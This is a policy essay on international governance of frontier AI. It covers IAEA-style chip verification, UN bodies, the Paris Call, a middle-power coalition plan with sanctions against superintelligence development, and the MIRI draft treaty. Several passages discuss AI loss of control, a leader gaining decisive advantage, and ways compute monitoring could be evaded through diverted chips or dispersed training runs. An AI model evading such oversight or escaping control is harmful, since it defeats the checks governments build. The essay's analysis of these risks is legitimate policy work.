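The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957 to help countries use nuclear technology peacefully and to check that they don't divert it to weapons. It also publishes safety standards for reactors, waste and transport, which are mostly advisory and take effect when countries write them into their own laws.

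Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each state declares what it has and where, and inspectors check these declarations by counting items, taking measurements, and installing seals and cameras. They use a unit called a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret programme alongside its declared sites, so the agency drew up an Additional Protocol, which gives it wider access in the states that accept it. The agency cannot punish states itself, but its board can refer them to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006.

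The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention that requires states to promptly report nuclear accidents that could send dangerous radiation across a border.

Incident reporting transfers to AI most easily. It requires only an agreed definition of a serious incident, a deadline and a list of people to call, so it can work without intrusive inspections. Safety standards transfer less well because engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands how to test a frontier model, and a good test can be out of date within a year.

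Inspectors need something to count, and Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes AI chips. Their supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each sensitive item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Large training runs are also hard to hide. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of Nvidia H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

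An inspector still has to find out what the chips are doing. Belfield describes one method, sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the inspector learns nothing else about what the chip is doing. If a company diverts 5% of its declared chips to a forbidden run, and diverted chips always fail the challenge, 60 random checks will find at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%. But a chip may also fail because it is busy serving ordinary customers, so a failed challenge is only a reason to investigate. The method also covers only declared chips, not smuggled ones.

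Finished models are even harder to keep track of. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, which is impossible with plutonium. Counting chips also becomes less useful if new methods let developers train dangerous models with much less compute or spread a training run over many small sites. Belfield accepts that the case for his scheme would then be much weaker.

His agency would start by running evaluations and linking national institutes, then move on to agreeing safeguards, monitoring compliance and finally trying out inspections of data centres. It would have the IAEA's dual mandate, giving members research, access and a share of the benefits in return for oversight. He would back it with a treaty that allows only states that comply to import advanced chips. This is a strong incentive but an awkward one for the Call's sponsors, because it would work only if the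 United States and Taiwan took part, and it could widen the access gap unless poorer countries got help to qualify.

The deepest problem with the analogy is that the NPT lets five states, including the United States and China, keep nuclear weapons and accept inspections only at civilian sites they volunteer. An exact copy for AI would require inspections of data centres in Finland and Kenya but not of OpenAI's. The IAEA also offers no precedent for middle powers building such an agency first and bringing in the superpowers afterwards. President Eisenhower proposed it to the UN in 1953, and the Soviet Union joined from the start.

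### What the UN already has

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence without recommending particular policies. It published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, the day the Call appeared. According to The Straits Times, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" and called on governments to adapt them. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the brief and encouraged experts from frontier companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The panel needs their help because companies hold much of the evidence about their newest systems and it cannot force them to share it.

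The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum where governments, companies and researchers discuss policy. The General Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. The Dialogue's co-chairs write a non-binding summary of each discussion. Neither the Dialogue nor the UN body that assesses the science has the authority to test models, receive incident reports or check data centres. The institution proposed in the Call's third demand would fill that gap.

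Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that members should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, similar to the UN's approach to climate change, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In a framework convention, states first agree on general aims and procedures, then negotiate specific duties in protocols. This makes it easy to join but slow to have any effect. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, and the first binding emission targets took effect in 2005.

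Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that politicians have lost control of the companies, not of the technology. Because a global treaty would take years, during which the companies could carry on, he says the EU and the United States could instead enforce existing AI and computer-crime laws now. He expects that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end reckless behaviour.

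He is right that enforcement could start sooner, and nothing in the Call prevents it. But enforcement would help foreigners less, because it relies on prosecutors in Brussels and Washington to act on harms in Canberra or Nairobi. Some treaties are also quick, such as the nuclear accident convention, which took five months because it was narrow and everyone had just seen why they needed it. This suggests that the Call's sponsors should negotiate incident reporting separately from the rest. Wyckoff (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argues that only a network of bodies can keep up with AI, and that governments should expand the existing network rather than consolidate it. The Call leaves room for this, as its signatories want to build on existing mechanisms.

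### What followed the Call

Two days after the launch, the UN Security Council discussed AI at France's initiative. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. Systems for evaluation and verification would follow, along with common testing standards and incident notification. Much of this overlaps with the Call's demands, so at least one leading developer does not object to them in principle.

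Norway has done the most to follow up. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reported that by October the government was working on a new AI safety strategy. At a meeting on 6 November, digitalisation minister Torgeir Micaelsen announced that the safety of the most advanced models would be Norway's top priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, and that Norway would follow up on the Call (Nordic Defence Sector, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*, 2026). This could bring in Sweden and Lithuania, which are not on the published list. The region's ministers also adopted a statement at the meeting on reducing their dependence on a few digital suppliers, so national resilience will compete with frontier safety for their attention.

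Macron's Paris Call followed on 9 November, after a meeting with about 50 participants. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the governments, developers and researchers supporting it promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. Governments plan to create confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders. Developers promised to disclose known risks, admit qualified independent evaluators and build ways to shut their models down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed.

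The Paris Call is more detailed than the first two demands of the Call for Control, and companies have put their names to it. It is weaker on the third demand, where the nearest equivalent is a promise to study a specific mechanism for international cooperation on warnings and incidents. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacked teeth, which seems fair, since Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French communiqué. Six states signed, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Only France had not already signed the Call for Control. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but were not among the six, and the EU sent no official representative.

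Three days later Micaelsen and Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, will share methods for testing models and knowledge of their risks, and the two governments will look for ways to make international rules more compatible. They also intend to explore shared computing infrastructure and military uses of AI. Only the parts on testing and rules clearly serve the aims of the Call, and the statement creates no legal obligations. Its main value may be that it ties Norway, a leading sponsor of the Call, to Britain, which has expertise in testing but did not join.

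Britain wants to conduct its own negotiations in the G20, where it holds the presidency in 2027. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has promised British leadership towards a global agreement and plans to put AI at the front of the agenda. The G20 is attractive because its members include the United States, China, Japan, India and France. But it works by consensus, so the United States could block any text it disliked. Kenya, Norway and Singapore are not members, and a deal among the largest economies could leave out some of the countries that the Call's access condition is meant to protect.

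### Whether only Washington and Beijing matter

Sceptics can accept all of this and still say that it misses the point, because the United States and China dominate AI development. They can argue that everyone benefits if those two governments agree on limits, but that an agreement among 20 other countries will not stop a training run in Texas if they don't. President Trump told the UN that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", according to The Irish Times, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against drifting towards global governance.

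Dialogue between the United States and China has produced little so far. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, they agreed on a hotline for warning each other of high-risk AI incidents. The American side also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump played down deeper cooperation, saying "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot". The summit produced no shared tests, limits on training or means of verification. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the preceding months were no better.

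A hotline between two governments also doesn't help other countries, and it would not have told Australia about the Medicare breach. Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, an opinion piece from February, argues that middle powers have to act because each superpower can use the other's speed as an excuse for its own. That is a reason for middle powers to act, but it doesn't show that they are able to.

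The objection matters more for some demands than others. Twenty governments can report incidents to each other, agree on common definitions and pool evaluators without permission from anyone. Companies may also go further than their home government. Three large American firms signed the Paris Call despite the White House's hostility to global rules, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the meeting that produced it. It is less clear whether middle powers can make independent testing compulsory, which depends on how much developers need their markets.

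The sceptics are mostly right about verification. An inspectorate that cannot enter American or Chinese data centres has little to inspect. China has at least not ruled out oversight. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should soon form a consensus-based global governance framework, though he also attacked American efforts to build supply chains without China, and Beijing has not signed the Call. China risks little by supporting talks while Washington is certain to refuse, so its willingness to admit foreign inspectors remains untested. Stubb is counting on both powers eventually seeing safeguards as in their own interest. If they do, it would help to have definitions, trained evaluators and a tested reporting system ready, because these take years to build and a crisis may leave only weeks to act.

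## The case for a coalition to stop superintelligence

The institution proposed in the Call for Control could verify very little unless the United States and China chose to take part. People at Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, have designed an agreement that starts without them. Middle powers would form a coalition and put growing pressure on anyone who tried to build superintelligence, including both superpowers.

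### Why the authors reject picking a side

The plan rests on the same team's forecast in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which assumes that AI will eventually do most of the work of AI research. From then on, whoever has the best AI would also improve it fastest, and so would keep pulling ahead until it had a decisive strategic advantage, the power to overcome every other actor. The paper predicts that such a race would end in one of three ways: one country wins and dominates everyone else; someone loses control of a very powerful system, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its say over the future; or a country that is falling behind attacks the leader's AI programme while it still can, and the superpowers go to war.

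Middle powers have little chance of winning the race to superintelligence, and few can stop it alone. They could ally with one superpower and hope it wins, a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager". The superpower would have to finish first, keep control of what it built, avoid a major war and then respect its ally's sovereignty. The ally could do nothing if it didn't. If a government put the chance of winning at 60%, and the chances of the later steps at 70%, 80% and 70%, each assuming the earlier steps succeed, the wager would have about a 24% chance of success. These numbers are invented, but fairly generous.

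To succeed, a coalition also needs enough countries to join and stay, and both superpowers to give way in time. The weakness of the wager therefore doesn't by itself make the coalition a better bet.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a related argument from the American side in *The Manhattan Trap*. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those assumptions, a race raises the risk of great-power war, of losing control of the systems and of undermining liberal democracy. If they are right, a coalition that pushed Washington to stop would be pushing it to act in its own interest.

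### How the agreement would work

Members would need a way to stop dangerous AI research at home and show each other that they had. For this, the proposal points to a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, which would limit the size of training runs, require monitoring of chips and restrict some research. The proposed coalition agreement mostly covers how to get other countries to accept such a system.

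Coalition members would first restrict exports of AI-related hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. One precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which limits trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. If the United States stayed out, ASML could no longer sell its lithography machines to American chipmakers, and a German hospital might have to stop using an American AI model. The import restrictions would hurt members quickly, because most of them buy AI from American companies.

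The agreement would also set red lines around kinds of AI research that members consider too dangerous for anyone to do outside the monitoring system, with penalties for crossing each one. A country that crossed one would first face tighter export controls. If it went on to more dangerous research, members would impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.

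Members would impose each penalty together. Outsiders would know in advance how the coalition would respond to each kind of research. Members would also share the harm from any retaliation, though a superpower could still threaten or reward them one at a time.

In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, on the argument that the most dangerous research is an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. Two nuclear powers can deter each other for decades because each can retaliate, but under the proposal's forecast, nobody could retaliate against the winner of an AI race.

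They hope that these measures will produce a cascade in which each new member makes staying outside a greater disadvantage. At some point either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining first, and the last holdout would face the rest of the world alone. The plan is attractive partly because a superpower could have a reason to join even if it doubted the danger.

### The 20% rule

These commitments take effect only once the signatories account for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Before that, a signature is only a conditional promise, so a country can sign early without paying for sanctions too weak to work or giving a superpower much reason to retaliate. The 20% threshold is intended to be enough to put real pressure on a superpower but reachable without one joining.

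The countries that signed the Call for Control have not endorsed this plan. The Jakarta Post reported that they want AI to stay under human direction, oversight and control, which is a much weaker position than threatening an embargo on the United States. But they have shown some willingness to act together on frontier AI, so they are a useful test of how demanding the rule is.

The table uses rounded estimates for 2025. The GDP figures are at market exchange rates and come from the International Monetary Fund, and the population figures come from the UN. World GDP was about $117 trillion and world population about 8.2 billion. The 20 countries together had a GDP of about $18.1 trillion and about 496 million people.

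| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 countries that signed the Call | 15.5% | 6% | Fails both tests |
| The 20 countries and the rest of the EU | 25% | 9% | Fails on population |
| The 20 countries and India | 19% | 24% | Narrowly fails on GDP |
| The 20 countries, India and Japan | 23% | 25% | Meets both tests |
| The 20 countries, the rest of the EU and India | 29% | 27% | Meets both tests |

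The European Commission's signature doesn't commit the EU's member states, so the table counts the rest of the EU separately.

The population test is much harder to meet. Germany produces over a quarter of the original group's GDP but has only 1% of the world's people. India would make up most of the shortfall by itself, and no other country outside the two superpowers comes close. Without India, even a group that included the whole EU would need about 870 million more people, which would require a set of countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil to join.

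The 19% figure is close enough to the threshold that a change in exchange rates could determine whether the countries meet it. If the agreement measured GDP by purchasing power, which values poorer countries' output more highly, the original 20 and India would probably meet the threshold.

A coalition could pass both tests and still put little pressure on the United States and China. The United States produces about 26% of world GDP and China about 17%, so a coalition of the minimum size would be trying to isolate two economies with more than twice its output. The tests also don't account for who makes the inputs AI developers need. The group in the table would still pass if Brazil replaced Japan, even though Japan makes essential chipmaking equipment and Brazil plays almost no part in producing advanced chips. The population test probably does more for the coalition's legitimacy, because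 it stops a small group of rich countries from claiming to act for the world.

### A draft that starts with Washington and Beijing

The MIRI treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives the United States and China the leading role. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country and that only the United States and China together could bring this about.

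According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft prohibits any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. Further training of an existing model could not exceed 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and any run above 10<sup>22</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues note that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, four times the limit. The draft would let people keep using such models but not train new ones that large.

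To check this, governments would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods, because such methods would weaken these limits.

The council that runs the agreement would initially have only two members, the United States and China, and would decide unanimously. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any monitored training run in any state in the agreement. A Finnish university that wanted to train a medium-sized model could therefore need permission from an American and a Chinese official. Middle powers would avoid domination by one superpower, but they would at first have to accept joint control by the United States and China. Other states with leverage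 over AI development might join the council later.

MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt all this at once. It proposes that the United States and China first jointly promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking AI chips within their own borders. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and give advance notice of major training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. The hotline that Trump and Xi agreed to in September resembles the secure channels in the second stage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet.

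MIRI also argues that a coalition can stop outsiders from training frontier models, even if many countries stay out, by controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Outsiders could not buy new chips, and their old ones would wear out or become obsolete. They could not rent computing power from members either, because members would check how customers used it. Members would get supervised access to the coalition's data centres for beneficial uses, and poorer members would get technical help and pay less of the cost.

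This is a good argument for MIRI's coalition, but it mostly doesn't carry over to one made up of middle powers. MIRI assumes that the United States and China are inside, so the outsiders have few chips. In the Conjecture and ControlAI version, the countries outside at the start hold more than 80% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch's figures. They could keep training for years on the chips they already have. MIRI worries that outsiders might discover methods that need much less compute, but expects this to take a compute-poor state many years. The United States, which would start outside the middle-power coalition, would have the chips and many of the best researchers. Middle powers could still slow the supply of new chips, but Conjecture and ControlAI expect the superpowers to build domestic supply chains within a few years.

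Both plans also require governments to admit inspectors to some of their most sensitive sites. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) names as a key uncertainty whether anyone could verify a moratorium and whether states would accept the monitoring required. It compares the difficulty to the obstacles that have long held back international control of atomic energy. The United States proposed such control in the Baruch Plan of 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

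### Whether the leader's advantage has to grow

The forecast of a permanent lead could hold even if the American lead is only six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, because a lead can stay constant in months and still grow in power. If capability doubles every year, a leader six months ahead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a good scale for capability, but the example shows that the forecast needs only fast acceleration, not a longer lead.

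Acceleration might not last, because new chips and long experiments take time however good the AI researchers are. Rivals can also steal a model or learn from published work, which would shorten the six months. The paper accepts that if progress levels off before AI can automate research, the future becomes much harder to predict.

The argument about extinction mostly holds even if the leading developer stays only modestly ahead, because it depends on whether developers can control very capable systems. Two evenly matched companies could each lose control of a dangerous system, and close competition may leave both with less time for precautions.

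Without runaway growth, the argument against siding with a superpower is much weaker. If several developers are at a similar level, an ally can change suppliers, and a superpower that still needs trade and military bases has reasons to treat the ally decently. A trailing superpower also has less reason to strike first if it expects to catch up next year. A government that fears extinction but doubts runaway growth could therefore still support a halt, but it would have less need for the plan's harsher measures.

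### What happens if the coalition comes too late

The paper concedes that even complete economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is close, because its leaders might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory.

A government that doesn't fear extinction will weigh the cost of isolation, C, against p × V, where V is the value it places on dominance and p is the chance of achieving it by continuing to develop superintelligence. Penalties deter the government only while C is greater than p × V. If isolation would cost $20 trillion and the government values dominance at $200 trillion, the penalties stop working when p reaches 10%. Each advance towards superintelligence raises p, and the coalition may be unable to raise C as fast.

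Economic pressure is therefore strongest when superintelligence seems far away, which is also when middle powers have the least reason to accept an embargo. The evidence most likely to alarm them, such as AI automating its own research, would also convince the superpowers that superintelligence was within reach. The 20% rule helps a little by letting countries commit early at low cost. But a coalition that waits for clear proof of danger will probably be too late to rely on economic pressure.

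Replying to a critic, a co-author argued that late sanctions could still slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence, which the co-author thinks would have a good chance of working. The claimed right of self-defence is therefore much more important than its place at the end of the ladder suggests, because if trade pressure fails, the coalition has to either use that right or give up.

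MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that some powerful people will want superintelligence whatever the risk, so threats won't stop them, and states that want to survive will have to make building it impossible. It compares this effort to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Hitler. The comparison fits a joint American and Chinese effort better than a middle-power one, because the wartime allies faced a common enemy, whereas the middle powers would have to treat their own main ally as the threat.

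Persuasion might achieve more than penalties. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a discussion of the MIRI treaty, a speaker argues that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner too. Better evidence about whether developers can control such systems would therefore help the coalition's cause even if nobody signed the treaty.

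### Whether the threat could cause a war

The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think this covers an attack that is about to happen, but others disagree. Treating research in a foreign laboratory as an armed attack would stretch the right of self-defence much further. A superpower would almost certainly reject the claim and treat any use of force against its data centres as aggression.

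The coalition would find it hard to avoid mistakes, because AI research leaves fewer visible traces than a missile site and a legal project can look much like a forbidden one. Suppose that 2 of 100 large projects cross a red line, and that the coalition's intelligence services catch 90% of violations but also wrongly flag 5% of the legal projects. They would raise about 1.8 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so nearly three in four alarms would be wrong. A mistaken attack would be worse than mistaken sanctions, because sanctions can be lifted once the mistake is discovered.

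The MIRI draft also allows states to use force, but only in an emergency or after trying the alternatives. They have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop when the dangerous activity stops. The council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate. These conditions would reduce the danger somewhat, but a council that needs both American and Chinese consent could hardly condemn either country. A middle-power coalition could copy the conditions, though a superpower outside it would have no reason to accept its judgement.

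Supporters of the coalition can fairly reply that the danger of war exists already. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that AI superpowers are in a position they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that bids for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They think this could be stable if states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, keep data centres away from cities and make them somewhat transparent to rivals. The coalition's published red lines and agreed penalties would serve the same purpose, and they seem safer than leaving each government to improvise.

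But deterrence between superpowers relies on each being able to hurt the other badly. None of the 20 countries that signed the Call has nuclear weapons, and 11 of them are in NATO with the United States, so they would be threatening the country they rely on for their defence. Adding India, France or Britain would bring nuclear weapons into the coalition, but these would probably not help much, because nuclear red lines against AI research would be vague and a nuclear threat is hard to carry out in small steps.

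A threat that the coalition probably wouldn't carry out could still do harm. The superpowers might hide their research, spread it over more sites or hurry to finish before the coalition was ready, any of which would make inspection harder. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht credits the plan's proponents with honesty about what stopping superintelligence from outside would take. But he considers the plan an all-in strategy with no way to back out, and impossible to sell to governments with such different politics.

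History also gives a reason for caution. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, China tested its first bomb in 1964, and the two countries have since avoided nuclear war. Supporters of the coalition plan would answer that Washington could still deter China after 1964, while nobody could deter a state with superintelligence. That answer assumes the leader would gain a decisive advantage, which is the least certain part of the plan's forecast.

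A coalition could keep the 20% rule, the shared red lines and the milder trade penalties without claiming a right to use force. It would be weaker late in a race, when, according to the proposal, trade pressure is likely to fail. But Germany or Canada could consider joining without first deciding whether it would ever attack an ally, and the superpowers would have less reason to treat every new member as an enemy.

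## The case for putting national interests and safe deployment first

Anton Leicht also objects to milder forms of pressure. On 22 January 2026, two days after Carney's speech in Davos, he argued that AI safety advocates keep asking middle powers to do something they can't, and urged the advocates to help their own countries use AI well instead. He uses the term for the funders, researchers and policy groups that focus on catastrophic risks from very advanced AI.

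### Why Leicht thinks outside pressure fails

Safety advocates abroad usually reason that the worst risks arise when companies develop AI and that this happens in the United States and China, so work elsewhere matters only if it changes what those two countries do. Leicht sees this reasoning behind European safety laws, attempts to lobby Washington through its allies, research into supply-chain leverage, and campaigns for a treaty. Rules on what companies may sell in Europe fit this reasoning because a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for one market, so it has to change the one it sells everywhere.

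He argues that such rules worked best when they attracted little attention. Mid-level officials agreed on technical requirements, companies adapted to them, and the rules were well entrenched by the time they met serious opposition. He cites the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as a success and the much-delayed AI Act as a weaker later attempt. He expects a company that finds a foreign rule too burdensome to ask the White House for help, and doubts that even a Democratic administration would encourage Europeans to keep regulating American AI firms. He also says the UN has no real power over an issue when a major power objects.

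Others shared some of this pessimism but drew a different lesson. As the AI summit in Delhi began that February, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted little progress on international governance and recommended smaller, regional gatherings. Leicht's *What AI Summits Are For* concluded that the best international policy was to fix national strategies.

Leicht thinks these efforts have done harm by making safety work less popular in the United States, where opponents now dismiss proposals as European imports. Abroad, an advocate who wants a country to use its limited influence over Washington for the whole world's benefit seems to be working against that country. Leicht complains that safety groups have hesitated to support European data centres and models because these might add a competitor to the AI race. That hesitation makes the groups less credible when a government wants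 advice on jobs or defence, and the staff they assign to treaty campaigns can't work on anything else.

His evidence for this damage is mostly his own observation of policy debates, and he concedes that the worst of it, a backlash against the coalition plan, had not yet happened. He also wants some groups to keep working on global aims, partly so that new groups can publicly disagree with them.

### Four reasons the work matters for the world

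Misuse may hit middle powers early, because their governments focus less on AI and their citizens are rich enough to be worth robbing or blackmailing. Leicht sees an opportunity here, because Europeans would have to pay for defences that also help other countries. Alarmed Americans might try to regulate the models instead, but he thinks Europeans can't. He suggests linking the defences to Europe's rearmament, since governments are already spending money on security.

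His second reason is economic. If AI replaces American workers, Washington can tax the companies that profit and support the people who lose their jobs. A Spanish worker who loses a job to an American model can't count on that support, because much of the profit goes to California. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht adds that American voters also have some power over whether companies build systems that replace workers. He accepts that economists disagree about how many jobs AI will replace.

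Differences in growth would make the problem worse. Suppose two equally rich countries grow at 2% and 5% a year. After ten years the second is about 34% richer. If it grows at 12% instead, it ends up about two and a half times as rich. Leicht thinks a gap that large could leave millions of people in middle powers destitute.

Middle powers could still tax local firms that use AI, and AI services sold to their residents. Taxing the foreign developer is harder. Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. In his interview with Reed, Leicht preferred corporate income tax to taxing the volume of AI output or taking public stakes in AI companies. He also wants more flexible labour markets. He says a country that protects every job might hold unemployment at 5% for a year or two, but its firms could then fail and unemployment could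 reach 15%. His two proposals depend on each other, because a corporate tax raises little from firms that foreign competitors have driven out of business.

The third reason is that uneven access to AI could start wars. A country that gets a powerful new capability first may attack while its advantage lasts, or a rival may attack before the gap widens. Leicht's earlier essay, *The Awareness Gap*, describes other ways a neglectful government could cause trouble. It might accept Chinese AI infrastructure and the long-term dependence that comes with it, or try to slow AI progress by blocking exports of chipmaking machines. Conjecture and ControlAI want middle powers to organise that kind of pressure, while Leicht fears that desperate countries will turn to it as a last resort.

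His fourth reason, better national strategy, is a means to the other three. Few people both understand advanced AI and know how to influence policy, and safety groups employ many of them. He wants them to help governments plan for AI, even if this makes those governments less interested in safety regulation for now. A country that became strong this way might eventually influence AI development after all. But it would be hard to know when to stop building strength and start using it, since a government could always find a reason to wait.

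### Defences a country can build by itself

Cyber defence includes routine work, such as replacing old software, keeping backups and separating hospital equipment from office email, as well as finding out what attackers' tools can do. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute published an evaluation in April 2026 of how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview performed in simulated cyberattacks. Anthropic says the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, so defenders could use it to find those flaws before attackers do.

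But Britain could run its tests only because Anthropic gave it access. The company's initial programme covered 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and over 40 unnamed organisations. Most governments had no access. They could still replace old software without anyone's permission, but they had to guess how urgent the work was.

Screening DNA orders would work even if an AI model had already given someone dangerous instructions. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins, and check who the customer is before shipping anything suspicious. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make such checks compulsory in the EU, and it went to the European Parliament and national governments for negotiation in 2026. Screening isn't complete protection, because a customer may split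 an order between several companies or make DNA on their own machine.

In responding to the Medicare breach, Services Australia could take its portal offline without foreign approval, but it needed OpenAI's email to learn of the security hole. Chatham House therefore wants to strengthen the existing network for sharing information about AI risks, whose members include the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan, so that it can pass on warnings and support cross-border response teams. It also suggests that Switzerland, Singapore or Britain host emergency channels between governments and companies.

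### Whether adoption matters more than the largest model

Leicht's programme overlaps with a wider argument that middle powers gain more from using AI well than from owning the biggest system. The simplest version is *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a guest commentary published in February 2026 by RUSI, a British defence think tank. It argues that a model near the frontier is good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping, and that the gains come from fitting it into how people already work. It proposes a partnership between Britain and Canada with joint procurement, common standards and shared military test sites. It also calls for the two countries to test models together for threats, including existential ones, whereas Leicht is more inclined to leave such dangers to Washington.

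The Foundation for American Innovation paper likewise says that the race still open to middle powers is adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht wrote it with Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, so it isn't independent support for Leicht's view. They also ask how countries can guarantee their access to imported frontier models, which matters less if models near the frontier are good enough.

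Leicht's *Import Imperatives* explains why they may not be. Where AI systems compete directly, how good a country's systems need to be depends on how good its opponent's are. Financial traders already pay heavily to be microseconds faster. If an attacker's model finds a flaw in a day and the defender's takes a week, it doesn't help that the defender's model is better than last year's. A hospital that uses AI to schedule appointments has no such opponent. RUSI's argument is therefore probably right for most everyday uses, and Leicht's for cyber defence and some kinds of commerce.

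Chatham House differs from both. Its February paper recommends sovereign AI strategies, which cover influencing and developing AI as well as deploying it. Its commentary on cyber threats agrees that middle powers won't break the superpowers' dominance, but argues that they should coordinate with each other instead of aligning with a superpower. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open-source AI critical for middle powers’ global standing* (2026) says that Europe, Britain and Japan don't need their own ChatGPT but should make open-source AI a national priority. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) identifies physical and industrial AI as the most realistic opening for middle powers, because they are strong in manufacturing and robotics and have data from running factories.

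Uppsala University (2026) warns that a country which depends on foreign AI systems gives up control over how developers build them and what values they embed. Adopting those systems more effectively doesn't restore that control. Leicht himself became less confident in June, after Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best model, and wrote in *The Moonshot* (2026) that sceptics like him had been too quick to dismiss the idea of middle powers building their own frontier model.

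### Which national measures help other countries

Leicht expects national defences to have good effects abroad, and some clearly do. In 2017 a computer worm disrupted hospitals across England and spread to more than 200,000 computers worldwide, until a researcher found a way to switch it off, which protected people everywhere. A software fix or a better method of testing models can spread almost as widely if the country that develops it shares it. But a country that finds a flaw and keeps it secret for its own spies leaves people in other countries exposed.

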